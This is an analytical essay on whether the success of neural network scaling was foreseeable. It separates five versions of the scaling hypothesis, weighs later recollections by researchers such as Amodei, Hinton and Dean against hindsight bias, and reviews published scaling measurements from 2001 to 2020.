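# Was the Success of Neural Network Scaling Obvious? Later Claims and the Record of 2012 to 2022

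## What was scaled, and what it would mean for the result to have been obvious

Scaling a neural network means making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power, while keeping its basic design. Between 2012 and 2022 the largest networks grew from tens of millions of adjustable numbers to hundreds of billions, and the field went from programs that could label photographs to ChatGPT, a chatbot that could converse on nearly any subject. The view that scaling known methods produces ever more general ability is called the scaling hypothesis. Many people now say that the success of scaling was obvious, while others say that hardly anyone believed in it. We can check both claims against documents from those years, but first we need to define what the success consisted of.

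A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and sends the sum through a simple fixed function to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by how many it has. The parameters start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions the network also does well on examples that were not in its training data.

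For a language model, the examples are text and the task is to predict what comes next. Given the words "She poured the tea into the", the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, perhaps 60% to "cup", 10% to "pot", and very little to "piano". If the real text continues with "cup", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave "cup", which is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. A worse network that gave "cup" only 5% would get a penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The model's loss is the average of this penalty over a large body of text, and lower is better. In pretraining, which is the first stage of training and was for years also the largest, the model works through a very large body of text in this way. Developers then usually train it further on smaller, more selective material.

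Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by the 2020 release of the language model GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives that model's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

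Part of the later disagreement comes from the impression that predicting the next word is a narrow skill. To put a high probability on "859" after "347 + 512 =", however, a network must either have memorised that sum or have some way of adding. Branwen argued that memorising is easier for a small network with little data, but becomes more wasteful than adding for a large network trained on countless sums, so training eventually favours actual addition. This is a reason to think that learning to predict text might also produce other abilities, but in 2020 it was a hypothesis about mechanism that one could reasonably doubt.

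### The models and their sizes

| Date | Model | Parameters | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | about 60 million | Beat older methods by a wide margin at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | about 117 million | Pretraining on text, followed by separate training for each task |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion | Wrote coherent passages of text |
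| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Took on new tasks from a few examples in its prompt |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | not published | A chatbot for the general public |

Only the middle three rows come close to a pure case of scaling. AlexNet was an image network of a different design. The GPT models all use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and OpenAI changed it so little that Branwen called GPT-3 "a magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018". GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and was trained on far more text. OpenAI had also trained the model underlying ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, so ChatGPT's success can't be attributed to scaling alone.

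### Five claims under one name

The scaling hypothesis comes in at least five strengths, and an argument about who believed it goes nowhere until the parties settle on one.

- **Claim 1 (gains):** Larger networks with more data do better at their training task.
- **Claim 2 (regularity):** The improvement follows a smooth curve that one can extend to larger sizes.
- **Claim 3 (breadth):** A model trained only to predict text gains many other abilities as it grows.
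- **Claim 4 (investment):** The expected gains justify spending ten to a thousand times more now.
- **Claim 5 (sufficiency):** Scaling known methods is enough to reach human-level general intelligence.

A person can consistently hold any one of these claims and reject the next. Branwen, an enthusiast, accepted Claim 1 and did not doubt that larger models were better, but he had serious doubts about Claim 2. By his own account, he had read the results of several large models before GPT-3 as a sign that the curves were starting to bend, and had thought that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 then reached 175 billion parameters with no bend in the curve, in his words "to the surprise of most (including myself)".

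The gap between Claims 2 and 3 is wider. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, collects cases in which a model's loss fell smoothly with size but a particular ability did not improve smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The figure was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A researcher who had only the smaller models could have extended the loss curve and correctly predicted the loss at 175 billion parameters. The data from those models would also have supported the wrong conclusion that text prediction does not teach arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and the single ability to the weather on a given day.

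Claim 4 brings in money and timing. Computer chips get cheaper for the same work, so someone convinced of the first three claims might still have preferred to wait five years. Claim 4 also doesn't strictly depend on Claim 3, since a company with a large translation service could have found a tenfold increase worthwhile for better translation alone. The step from Claim 4 to Claim 5 is larger still. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, evidently accepts Claim 4, since he spends on scaling at the highest level in the industry. But he is undecided on Claim 5, and puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, as the news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

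### Where the claims stand in December 2026

Claim 1 has held up, and nobody of note disputes it now.

Claim 2 has held up for loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a predictable relation between training compute and performance across six orders of magnitude of model size. It also warns that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute, are empirical regularities, "not mathematical guarantees", and that they concern technical measures more than usefulness. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model improved in line with the scaling laws.

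Scores on actual tests are a little more complicated. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score models reach on each of six tests for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of the six tests the curves still held, with an error below 2%. In mathematics the best score for a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising, so something besides the size of pretraining was raising the scores.

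A large part of that something is reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming a computer can check the answers automatically, so the model can practise on many problems. Another part is computation at the time of use. Developers let the model write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often improve the answer. The reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT in 2022 relied on people's ratings of answers; practice on automatically checked problems and long chains of steps became common only later. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of possible routes beyond human-level AI, the training stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Transformer adds that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.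 The two claims are compatible because the later stages mainly improve how a model uses what it knows.

This matters for Claim 3, which in its strict form is about a model trained only to predict text. That form was tested in 2020 and was right. GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams and do arithmetic from examples in a prompt, with no special training for any of these tasks. More recently, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic computation. These results show how broad the abilities of scaled networks have become, but they are weak evidence that next-word prediction alone would produce such abilities,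 because the leading models of 2026 have had a great deal of other training.

The answer on Claim 4 depends on what counts as a gain. Branwen cited an estimate of about $5 million for training GPT-3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing costs of the largest training runs at about $500 million. The industry has therefore increased its spending per run about a hundredfold, which is well within the range the claim names, and the models have become much more capable. The claim is still open on financial returns, and the same report calls investments of hundreds of billions of dollars a bet on uncertain returns.

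Claim 5 is still disputed. *From AGI to ASI* reports a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe, including reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use, will not reach human-level general intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long said so. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, says that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is now back in an age of research. Transformer, however, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and says it is increasingly likely that language models will cross some threshold of general intelligence before any rival approach is ready.

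Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a "known method". *From AGI to ASI* lists missing pieces such as working memory and the ability to keep learning after training, and classes them as evolutions of the current approach. A reader who counts such additions as known methods could accept the consensus and still think Claim 5 roughly right. The November proofs do not settle the question, since a system can prove theorems and still be unable to learn a job over several months.

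### What "obvious" would require

Anyone who looks back at 2012 to 2022 knowing the outcome is at risk of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome more predictable than it seemed beforehand. The classic demonstration is the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. He told some students no outcome and told others that one of the four had happened, whether or not it had. In one group that was told no outcome, students gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while comparable students who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all his cases, reporting an outcome raised its apparent likelihood by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff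 told a further group to answer as if they did not know the result, the gap was still 9.2 points. Students who had to guess the answers of other, uninformed students did hardly better.

Two of his other findings are even more relevant to the history of scaling. Knowing the outcome changed which facts in the passage people thought important, so that details which fitted the outcome began to look like signs of it. Fischhoff and a colleague also asked people to recall their own forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

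The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful repetition of the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, so it would be wrong to subtract ten points from everyone's recollection as a standard correction. Still, the finding is a good reason to prefer a document from the time over a memory of it. Fischhoff also allowed that some revision after the fact is legitimate, because an outcome can teach people how the world works. Someone who now takes the scaling curves of 2017 more seriously than readers did in 2017 may well be right to do so, but it would be a mistake to suppose that those readers knew what came later.

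The word "obvious" also conflates three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether anyone believed the claim, which a single emphatic letter from the right year would settle. The second is how many people believed it. One letter is almost no help with that, and answering it takes surveys, or at least some idea of who was silent and why. The third is whether the belief was justified, which depends on what a competent person could have read or measured at that date, and on how much confidence it supported. Letters and surveys can't establish this, and neither can the outcome, since people are sometimes right for bad reasons. For one of the five claims to have been obvious in, say, 2018, the public evidence of 2018 would have to have warranted high confidence in that claim. If most experts disagreed despite such evidence, their failure to see it needs an explanation.

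Evidence on these questions is strong when it predates the outcome, is specific about which claim it supports, and comes from someone who stood to lose something by being wrong. "I always thought bigger models would work", said in 2024, meets none of these conditions. Branwen's essay is much stronger evidence. He wrote it in the weeks and months after GPT-3's release, with his reputation at risk. It includes a forecast that readers could check, that models would beat a commonsense-reasoning test called WinoGrande by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. He also admits in the essay that he had been surprised, which is a recollection, but a recent one that does not flatter him.

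A company risks more by spending money than by publishing a claim, so its budget can be better evidence of conviction than anything its researchers wrote. But a budget seldom shows which claim the company believed. A firm that paid for a very large model in 2020 may have believed Claim 3, believed only Claim 1, or feared what a competitor would do.

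## Later statements that everyone knew, or that nobody did

By Branwen's account, researchers went from dismissing GPT-3 to calling it obvious within two years. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote that the May 2020 announcement seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace". His May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, says the consensus at first was that the results were disappointing and that training such a large model had been a colossal waste. Half a year later, people had tried the model, the paper had won an award, and researchers "were scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". By 2022 they were no longer impressed and thought it "boringly obvious" that a larger model with more data would do better, and that building one was "just" engineering.

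These observations come from a single partisan of scaling, Branwen, who admits that the case for it struck him as numerology in the 2000s. He links to one example of the early disappointment but names nobody who switched sides. The people who found GPT-3 disappointing in June 2020 may not be the same people who found it obvious that December, so opinion in the field may only seem to have changed because different people spoke up at different times.

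The 2022 essay also contains a remark that fits badly with a story of mass conversion. Branwen lists scaling's status as "still a minority paradigm" among the things that could still go wrong, and says that most deep learning researchers ignore it and many actively dislike it. Researchers could find one claim about scaling obvious and still reject another. "Of course a larger model scores better" is Claim 1 (gains). A researcher could have said that in both 2019 and 2022 while believing that scaling was a dead end as a route to general intelligence, which is a rejection of Claim 5 (sufficiency). "Dead end" is one of the complaints on Branwen's list. So some of the apparent converts may not have changed their minds. A real convert would be someone who doubted in early 2020 that a text predictor would learn new tasks from a few examples, and who said a year later that they had expected it.

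Some successes attract no claims of foresight. Branwen points out that nobody expected diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to take over image generation after 2020, and that he had not seen anyone try to explain afterwards why they should have. Foresight about scaling is probably easier to claim because the idea fits in one sentence, and because many researchers had trained a larger network and got a better result.

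### "Only engineering", "they knew" and "nobody believed it"

The best-known dismissal by a named researcher came from Yann LeCun, then at Meta, in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* quotes him as saying, "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative." He added that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other labs, though he called the chatbot "well put together", according to The Decoder. Slashdot's *ChatGPT 'Not Particularly Innovative' and 'Nothing Revolutionary', Says Meta's Chief AI Scientist* (2023) gives his reasons, which were that Google had invented the transformer and that LeCun had been advocating self-supervised learning, in which the answers a model learns from come from the data itself (as when it predicts the next word of a text),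 "even before OpenAI existed".

Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, noted that the headline on this story read like sour grapes, since it appeared on the day of reports that Microsoft would invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. That may be unfair to LeCun, who was talking about who invented the techniques and was largely right. But his statement contains none of the five claims. He did not say that he had expected a scaled-up transformer to converse on nearly any subject, and he has long rejected Claim 5. His remark is therefore not evidence that experts saw ChatGPT coming.

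More generally, "it was only engineering" is a weak argument that a result was obvious, because it describes only the kind of work the result needed. Engineers can be as uncertain as scientists about whether something will work. Branwen's doubts before GPT-3 are an example.

The argument that "it was only extrapolation" is stronger, because by 2020 there was a curve to extrapolate. But the curve predicted only the loss, which is Claim 2 (regularity), and most people were surprised by the model's new abilities. In his 2020 essay, Branwen asked whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that these abilities would appear where they did, and whether anyone knew what a still larger model would learn. He answered both questions "Not that I know of."

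People now often claim that whole companies foresaw the success of scaling. Jeremy Andrews, who runs a web development firm, makes a typical claim in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*. He says the leading AI companies, including Google, DeepMind and Anthropic, "knew that scaling would work" years before the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic was founded in 2021, less than two years before that release. More importantly, Branwen wrote in 2020 that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei at OpenAI did. In his view, DeepMind expected to find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as one might copy a brain module by module, and to scale each piece once it had been found. This was an outsider's guess, but he made it at the time. His account and Andrews's can both be true only if "scaling would work" means something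 close to Claim 1.

The opposite statements, which say that hardly anyone believed, also vary in strength. When an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton in June 2025 why people call him the godfather of AI, he answered that not many people had believed "we could make neural networks work" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He was talking about the decades after 1950, when the rival idea was that intelligence had to rest on logic. This belief is weaker than Claim 1, since a person could think that neural networks work and have no opinion on how large they should be. In a remark that Branwen quoted in 2020, Sutskever recalled that people "didn't believe large neural networks could be trained" and said that the missing ingredient had been conviction. His remark concerns Claim 1 and, in part, the willingness to pay in Claim 4 (investment).

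Interviewers often make the strongest version of the claim on their guests' behalf. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel opened a 2023 conversation, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, by telling Amodei that he was "one of the very few people who has seen scaling coming for years". He added that very few people besides Amodei and Sutskever had extrapolated from speech recognition and games to general intelligence. That is close to Claim 5. Even if Hinton is entirely right that neural network researchers were isolated in the 1980s, we couldn't infer from that how many people in 2019 expected great things of language models.

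### Dario Amodei and the "big blob of compute"

Amodei has given the most detailed recollections of anyone involved, and he has dated his conviction in several ways. He told Patel in 2023 that he formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017. It began at the Chinese company Baidu, where he joined Andrew Ng's group and his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He had plenty of data and graphics processors. He tried the simplest experiments, such as adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and saw very consistent patterns. He assumed at first that the patterns held only for speech. Then he saw them again at OpenAI in networks that played the video game Dota, and in robotics, where many people thought scaling had failed because so little data existed.

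Amodei says he became convinced about language later. He held the abstract view that predicting text has almost no ceiling as a task, but what persuaded him was GPT-1, Alec Radford's 2018 model, which could be adapted to many different tasks with a little extra training. He called it "sort of halfway to everywhere".

In a second interview with Patel in early 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that he still held the hypothesis he had held "all the way back in 2017", which he had set out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". By his account, he argued there that clever new methods matter very little and that only about seven things matter a lot. These are the amount of raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that "can scale to the moon", and two items about keeping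 the calculations numerically stable.

The date of this memo is uncertain by about a year. Amodei placed it in 2017, but a moment later he said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and GPT-1 came out in June 2018. He also said that Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods with more computation beat human ingenuity, followed "a couple years later". It appeared in March 2019, which fits 2017 better than the summer of 2018. Later in the interview Amodei spoke of "2017 when Alec Radford was doing GPT-1", so he may have meant that the model already existed inside OpenAI, but he could just as easily have misremembered. The date matters a little because a memo from before GPT-1 would have been a bolder guess about language than one from after it.

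A copy of the memo would settle the question, but it does not appear to have been published, and there may be no electronic copy with a reliable date. According to The Information, carried in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), Amodei used to write memos at OpenAI on a computer with no network connection and hand out printouts to colleagues. He also reportedly pushed for reviews of "information hazards" and had many of his team's code repositories and chat channels made private. If these reports are right, some of the best evidence about what insiders believed may be in unpublished printouts.

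For now, we have only Amodei's description of the memo, given roughly eight years later, and it mixes the memo's ideas with later ones. As examples of a scalable objective, he mentioned rewards for correct mathematics and code, and training on human ratings of answers. Those are the standard examples of 2026, and it's hard to tell how many of them were in the original. He said the memo "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", so even by his account it was a general statement about what matters in machine learning and did not forecast GPT-3.

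Most of the apparent conflict between his dates disappears when we match each date to a claim.

| Date | What Amodei remembers | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | Consistent improvement in speech, then in games and robotics | Claims 1 and 2 |
| 2017 or 2018 | The memo: a few scalable ingredients matter, and clever methods hardly do | Claim 1 across all fields, leaning toward Claim 5 |
| 2018 | GPT-1 adapts to many tasks with a little extra training | A mild form of Claim 3 (breadth) |
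| 2019 | GPT-2 begins to generalise from broad internet text alone | Claim 3 in its strict form |
| 2020 | Scaling will keep working, but reinforcement learning may be a better use of compute | Doubt about how far to press Claim 4 |

The rows for 2018 and 2019 need explaining because Amodei praised GPT-1 in one interview and said in the other that it "didn't generalize well". Both statements can be true. Amodei was impressed that GPT-1 did well on a new task after further training on that task. But around the time of GPT-2, he could give a model a list of house prices and floor areas, and it would continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, without any training on that problem.

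Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he put the odds at about 50/50, and that he claimed at the time only that success was much more likely than others thought. They were discussing AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a data center", so the 50% probably refers to something like Claim 5. He now puts the chance of reaching that point within ten years at 90%. He also said in 2023 that a few years earlier one could have made a plausible case that the models would hit a wall at reasoning or programming, though he had not believed it himself. If one of the most committed people in the field was at even odds in 2019, it is hard to argue that Claim 5 was obvious to competent outsiders.

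The Information's reporting suggests that some of the people around him still took Claim 5 very seriously. Before GPT-3's training started, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach human-level general intelligence, and the worry delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months. This account comes from people speaking years later, and even a small probability would have been enough to justify caution. If the account is accurate, though, it counts against the idea that insiders simply knew what scaling would do, because they believed in it strongly enough to fear that GPT-3 would reach human-level general intelligence, and it did not.

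### Hinton and Dean on what they missed

Hinton's recollections are unusual because several of them describe how he was slow to see the value of scale. In Sana's interview transcript *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalls his student Sutskever always preaching that "you just make it bigger and it'll work better". Hinton thought this was "a bit of a copout" and believed the field needed new ideas as well. He now says that Sutskever "was basically right", though he adds that new ideas such as the transformer helped a lot.

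Hinton says he was doubtful because he and his colleagues thought at the time that computers might get a hundred times faster, and had no idea that the increase would be more like a billion. Someone who expects a hundredfold increase has good reason to look for clever ideas, because the gains from faster computers will soon run out. Hinton could have accepted Claim 1 in full and still thought Sutskever's advice poor, just because he underestimated how much faster computers would get.

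Hinton also had some early evidence on Claim 3 and discounted it. In about 2011 he, Sutskever and another student, James Martens, trained a network to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. It worked remarkably well, and its output looked as though the network understood something, but Hinton remembers that they "could never quite believe that it understood anything".

Even the success of AlexNet in 2012, which came from Hinton's own laboratory, did not fully convince him that larger models perform better (Claim 1). Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, introduces a discussion he moderated between Hinton and Google's chief scientist at NeurIPS in 2025. TeamDay's summary, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, quotes Hinton as admitting that he "didn't really fully get the lesson until 2014". The writer Robert Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton in 1983, doubts that even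 Hinton had the whole picture then. Wright thinks the power of today's language models was implicit in Hinton's approach "but only in a vague way". That seems about right, since Hinton had believed in neural networks for decades before he came to believe that larger ones perform better.

Jeff Dean made an earlier and larger error. For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, he trained neural networks in parallel on a machine with 32 processors, expecting this to be enough to make them very good. "I was completely wrong," he says in a talk that TeamDay's *A 15-Year Whirlwind Tour of How Modern AI Models Came to Be* summarises. He had needed something like a million times the power of one processor, so 32 fell short by a factor of about 30,000. At NeurIPS he said he had also made "a huge mistake" by not enlarging the network as he added processors.

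Dean dates his firm belief in scaling to 2012, when his team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network 60 times larger than any before it. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a 2025 interview transcript, he says the results "cemented" that belief and the team adopted the motto "bigger model, more data, better results". He describes the motto as "relatively true" since then. In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, published before ChatGPT, Dean (2022) gave a less dramatic account, in which conviction followed the evidence gradually. The field advanced rapidly as larger models kept producing better results, and engineers responded by looking for ways to train still larger ones.

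These men's accounts are not independent of one another. Sutskever learned from Hinton, and Hinton joined Google to work with Dean. Ng helped Dean found Google Brain and later led the Baidu group where Amodei first saw scaling patterns. Amodei says that shortly before OpenAI started, Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn", and that this persuaded him that the patterns he had seen in speech were general. Their memories agree partly because they had been persuading one another, and the views of a few connected laboratories don't show what the rest of the field thought.

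### Other ways an honest memory can mislead

Hindsight bias changes what a person remembers believing. A recollection can also mislead when the memory itself is perfectly accurate.

Many people now in the field never doubted scaling. Branwen thought that anyone who entered deep learning in 2017 or later would never appreciate how much had changed. Rereading older papers, he found authors who called a small version of GPT-2 "massively pretrained", treated a million sentences as a huge dataset, and were proud of training networks 20 layers deep. Someone who arrived in 2021 and says "everyone knew that bigger was better" may be accurately reporting what everyone around them said. Amodei, by contrast, was a newcomer whose way of thinking was unusual, but he did not know that it was. His first experience of AI was at Baidu, and he calls the result "almost like beginner's luck". He notes that a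 postdoctoral researcher would have had to come up with an idea that seemed clever and new.

Interviewers also choose whom to interview after they know who won. Suppose that in 2015 there were ten approaches, each with ten researchers firmly convinced of it. Whichever approach won, ten researchers would have been right, and podcasts would interview those ten. Their conviction would show very little about whether the evidence had favoured them. Hinton's work on Boltzmann machines shows how convincing a losing idea can feel. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski worked on these neural networks with random units, and both were convinced that the brain worked this way. Hinton calls it the most exciting research he has ever done, but he no longer thinks that the brain works that way. We hear about this failed conviction because Hinton became famous, whereas interviewers have never asked most of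 the people who were just as sure of something else in 2015 about their views.

People also tend to strengthen a weak claim when they retell it. The motto of Dean's team states only Claim 1. TeamDay's summary turns it into Claim 2 by calling it "the informal scaling law at Google Brain", years before anyone published formal ones. But a scaling law predicts how much better a model ten times larger will be, and the motto gives no number. The podcast Latent Space similarly advertises an interview with Dean as explaining "why he believed scaling would win decades early". Dean did believe in 1990 that more processors would help, but he was also, in his own words, completely wrong about how many. In both cases, someone describing Dean's words strengthened the claim, so it is worth checking the transcript before accusing a scientist of boasting.

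Many of the speakers benefit from the version they tell, and their interests conflict. The founder of an AI company benefits from saying that hardly anyone else saw it, since investors are partly paying for the founder's judgment, while a competitor's chief scientist benefits from saying that there was nothing new in it. An admission of error therefore generally deserves more weight than a claim of foresight, and Hinton's "copout" and Dean's "huge mistake" are among the more credible recollections. Even so, by 2025 a Nobel laureate or Google's chief scientist risked little by making such admissions, and they make good stories. Amodei told Patel that he had been "wrong about most things", and that being right about 10% of them puts a person head and shoulders above many others.

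## Published measurements of scaling, 2001 to 2022

We can compare these memories with the measurements researchers published at the time, which go back to 2001. For most of the period before 2017, these measurements concerned the amount of data or a single impressive network, and few of them would have let a reader predict how much a given increase in size would help.

### Gains without a formula

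In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several learning programs on a small task, choosing between commonly confused words such as "then" and "than", using larger and larger parts of a billion-word collection of text. The programs kept improving. Hestness, Narang and colleagues re-examined those results in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) and thought that the errors followed a power law (explained below). This supports the data half of Claim 1 (gains), although none of the programs was a deep neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen cites the same study to show that the curves of two methods can cross. A method that loses on a small dataset may win on a large one, which a researcher who compares methods only on one small dataset will not see.

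In their 2009 essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, drew a general rule from this kind of result: simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. They were making an argument rather than reporting a scaling experiment. The simple models they had in mind were largely tables of counted word sequences, so a reader could have accepted the argument without expecting anything from neural networks.

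AlexNet, in 2012, learned from 1.2 million photographs. In the contest that made it famous, the right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. This result came from a single network size, so it can't give a scaling curve. However, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also saw performance fall when they removed layers, and they wrote that faster graphics processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. Their paper, one of the most widely read in the field, thus stated Claim 1 as a prediction.

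The nearest equivalent for language came in 2016, when Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained recurrent networks (which read text one word at a time) on a benchmark of about a billion words. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is in effect the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Their best single model lowered the record from 51.3 to 30.0. Larger networks generally did better, which supports Claim 1 for text. But the best model also had about a twentieth as many parameters as the previous record holder, so a reader could just as well have concluded that design mattered more than size.

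In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues, also mostly at Google, studied scaling on a collection of 300 million images. They found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. This is a first step toward Claim 2 (regularity), but the formula can't hold indefinitely because it would eventually predict accuracy above 100%. Hestness and colleagues called the conclusion curious because their own experiments pointed to a power law, though the two curves look similar over a short range.

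### Power laws, from Baidu to OpenAI

A power law has the form error = a × x^(−b), where x is the amount of data (or parameters, or compute), a is a constant, and the exponent b sets how steeply the error falls. Multiplying x by ten multiplies the error by 10^(−b), whatever the starting value of x. A tenfold increase therefore halves the error if b = 0.3, but reduces it by only 11% if b = 0.05. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the curve becomes a straight line, which one can extend with a ruler. Returns diminish, because each further reduction of the same proportion requires another tenfold increase in x.

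Hestness and colleagues, at Baidu, were the first to look for such lines across several fields at once. They divided each dataset into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model size that performed best on each one. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. Their image networks had between 89,000 and 121 million parameters, and their speech networks had between 95,000 and 193 million. The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents and assumes that the lines continue.

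| Task | Data used | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 categories | 0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | up to 11,940 hours | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translating German to English | up to about 130 million tokens | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.01% to 4% of a billion-word collection | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
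| Predicting the next word | 0.1% to 40% of the same collection | 0.066 | about 36,000 times |

This strongly supports Claim 2, at least for data. Existing theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice the data, respectively. The results are not obviously encouraging about language. Next-word prediction, the task that later produced GPT-3, came last of the five. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly, and a company that read the table in 2017 might reasonably have invested in speech instead.

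The comparison is a little unfair to language, because some of a language model's loss can never be removed. The next word is not fully predictable. For example, a writer who has poured tea into a cup could equally have chosen a pot. A small percentage fall in the total loss may therefore be a large fall in the part that a model can still remove. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made this point about two years later in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and added that even a small decrease in that part might bring a large gain in quality.

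Baidu's researchers also found that changing a network's design moved the line up or down but didn't change its slope. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had nearly identical exponents. If that held generally, a better design was equivalent to a fixed multiple of data, and anyone with enough data could match it. They also found that larger networks drifted off the line on larger datasets until they retuned the training settings, such as how far each step shifts the parameters. A researcher who enlarged a network without retuning it and saw the gains fade would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about scaling, even from accurate measurements.

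The same paper shows that Claim 1 was a common view by 2017. Hestness and colleagues describe it as widely believed that more data and larger models should improve accuracy, and they present the size of the improvement as the open question. They also cite an earlier result from Deep Speech 2, the Baidu speech system that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. Its error fell along a power law as the data grew, while the size of the network stayed fixed (at 68 million parameters in the test they cite). This confirms Amodei's memory of steady gains in speech from more data, but not from the layers he also remembers adding.

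An engineer still could not use a power law in data to predict how well a particular model would do. Rosenfeld and colleagues addressed this in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). They pointed out that nobody had put the effect of model size into a predictive form, and they fitted one formula to model size and data together, for both images and text. By the end of 2019, published evidence supported Claim 2 for both data and model size, but the models tested were small by 2020 standards.

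In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured scaling over a much wider range. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting it. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. The loss on books and Wikipedia, which were not the training text, fell in parallel.

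This was the strongest published evidence for Claim 2 before GPT-3. On Claim 3 (breadth), Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it. They also had no theory of why the lines were straight, and admitted that without one it was hard to say when to trust the trends.

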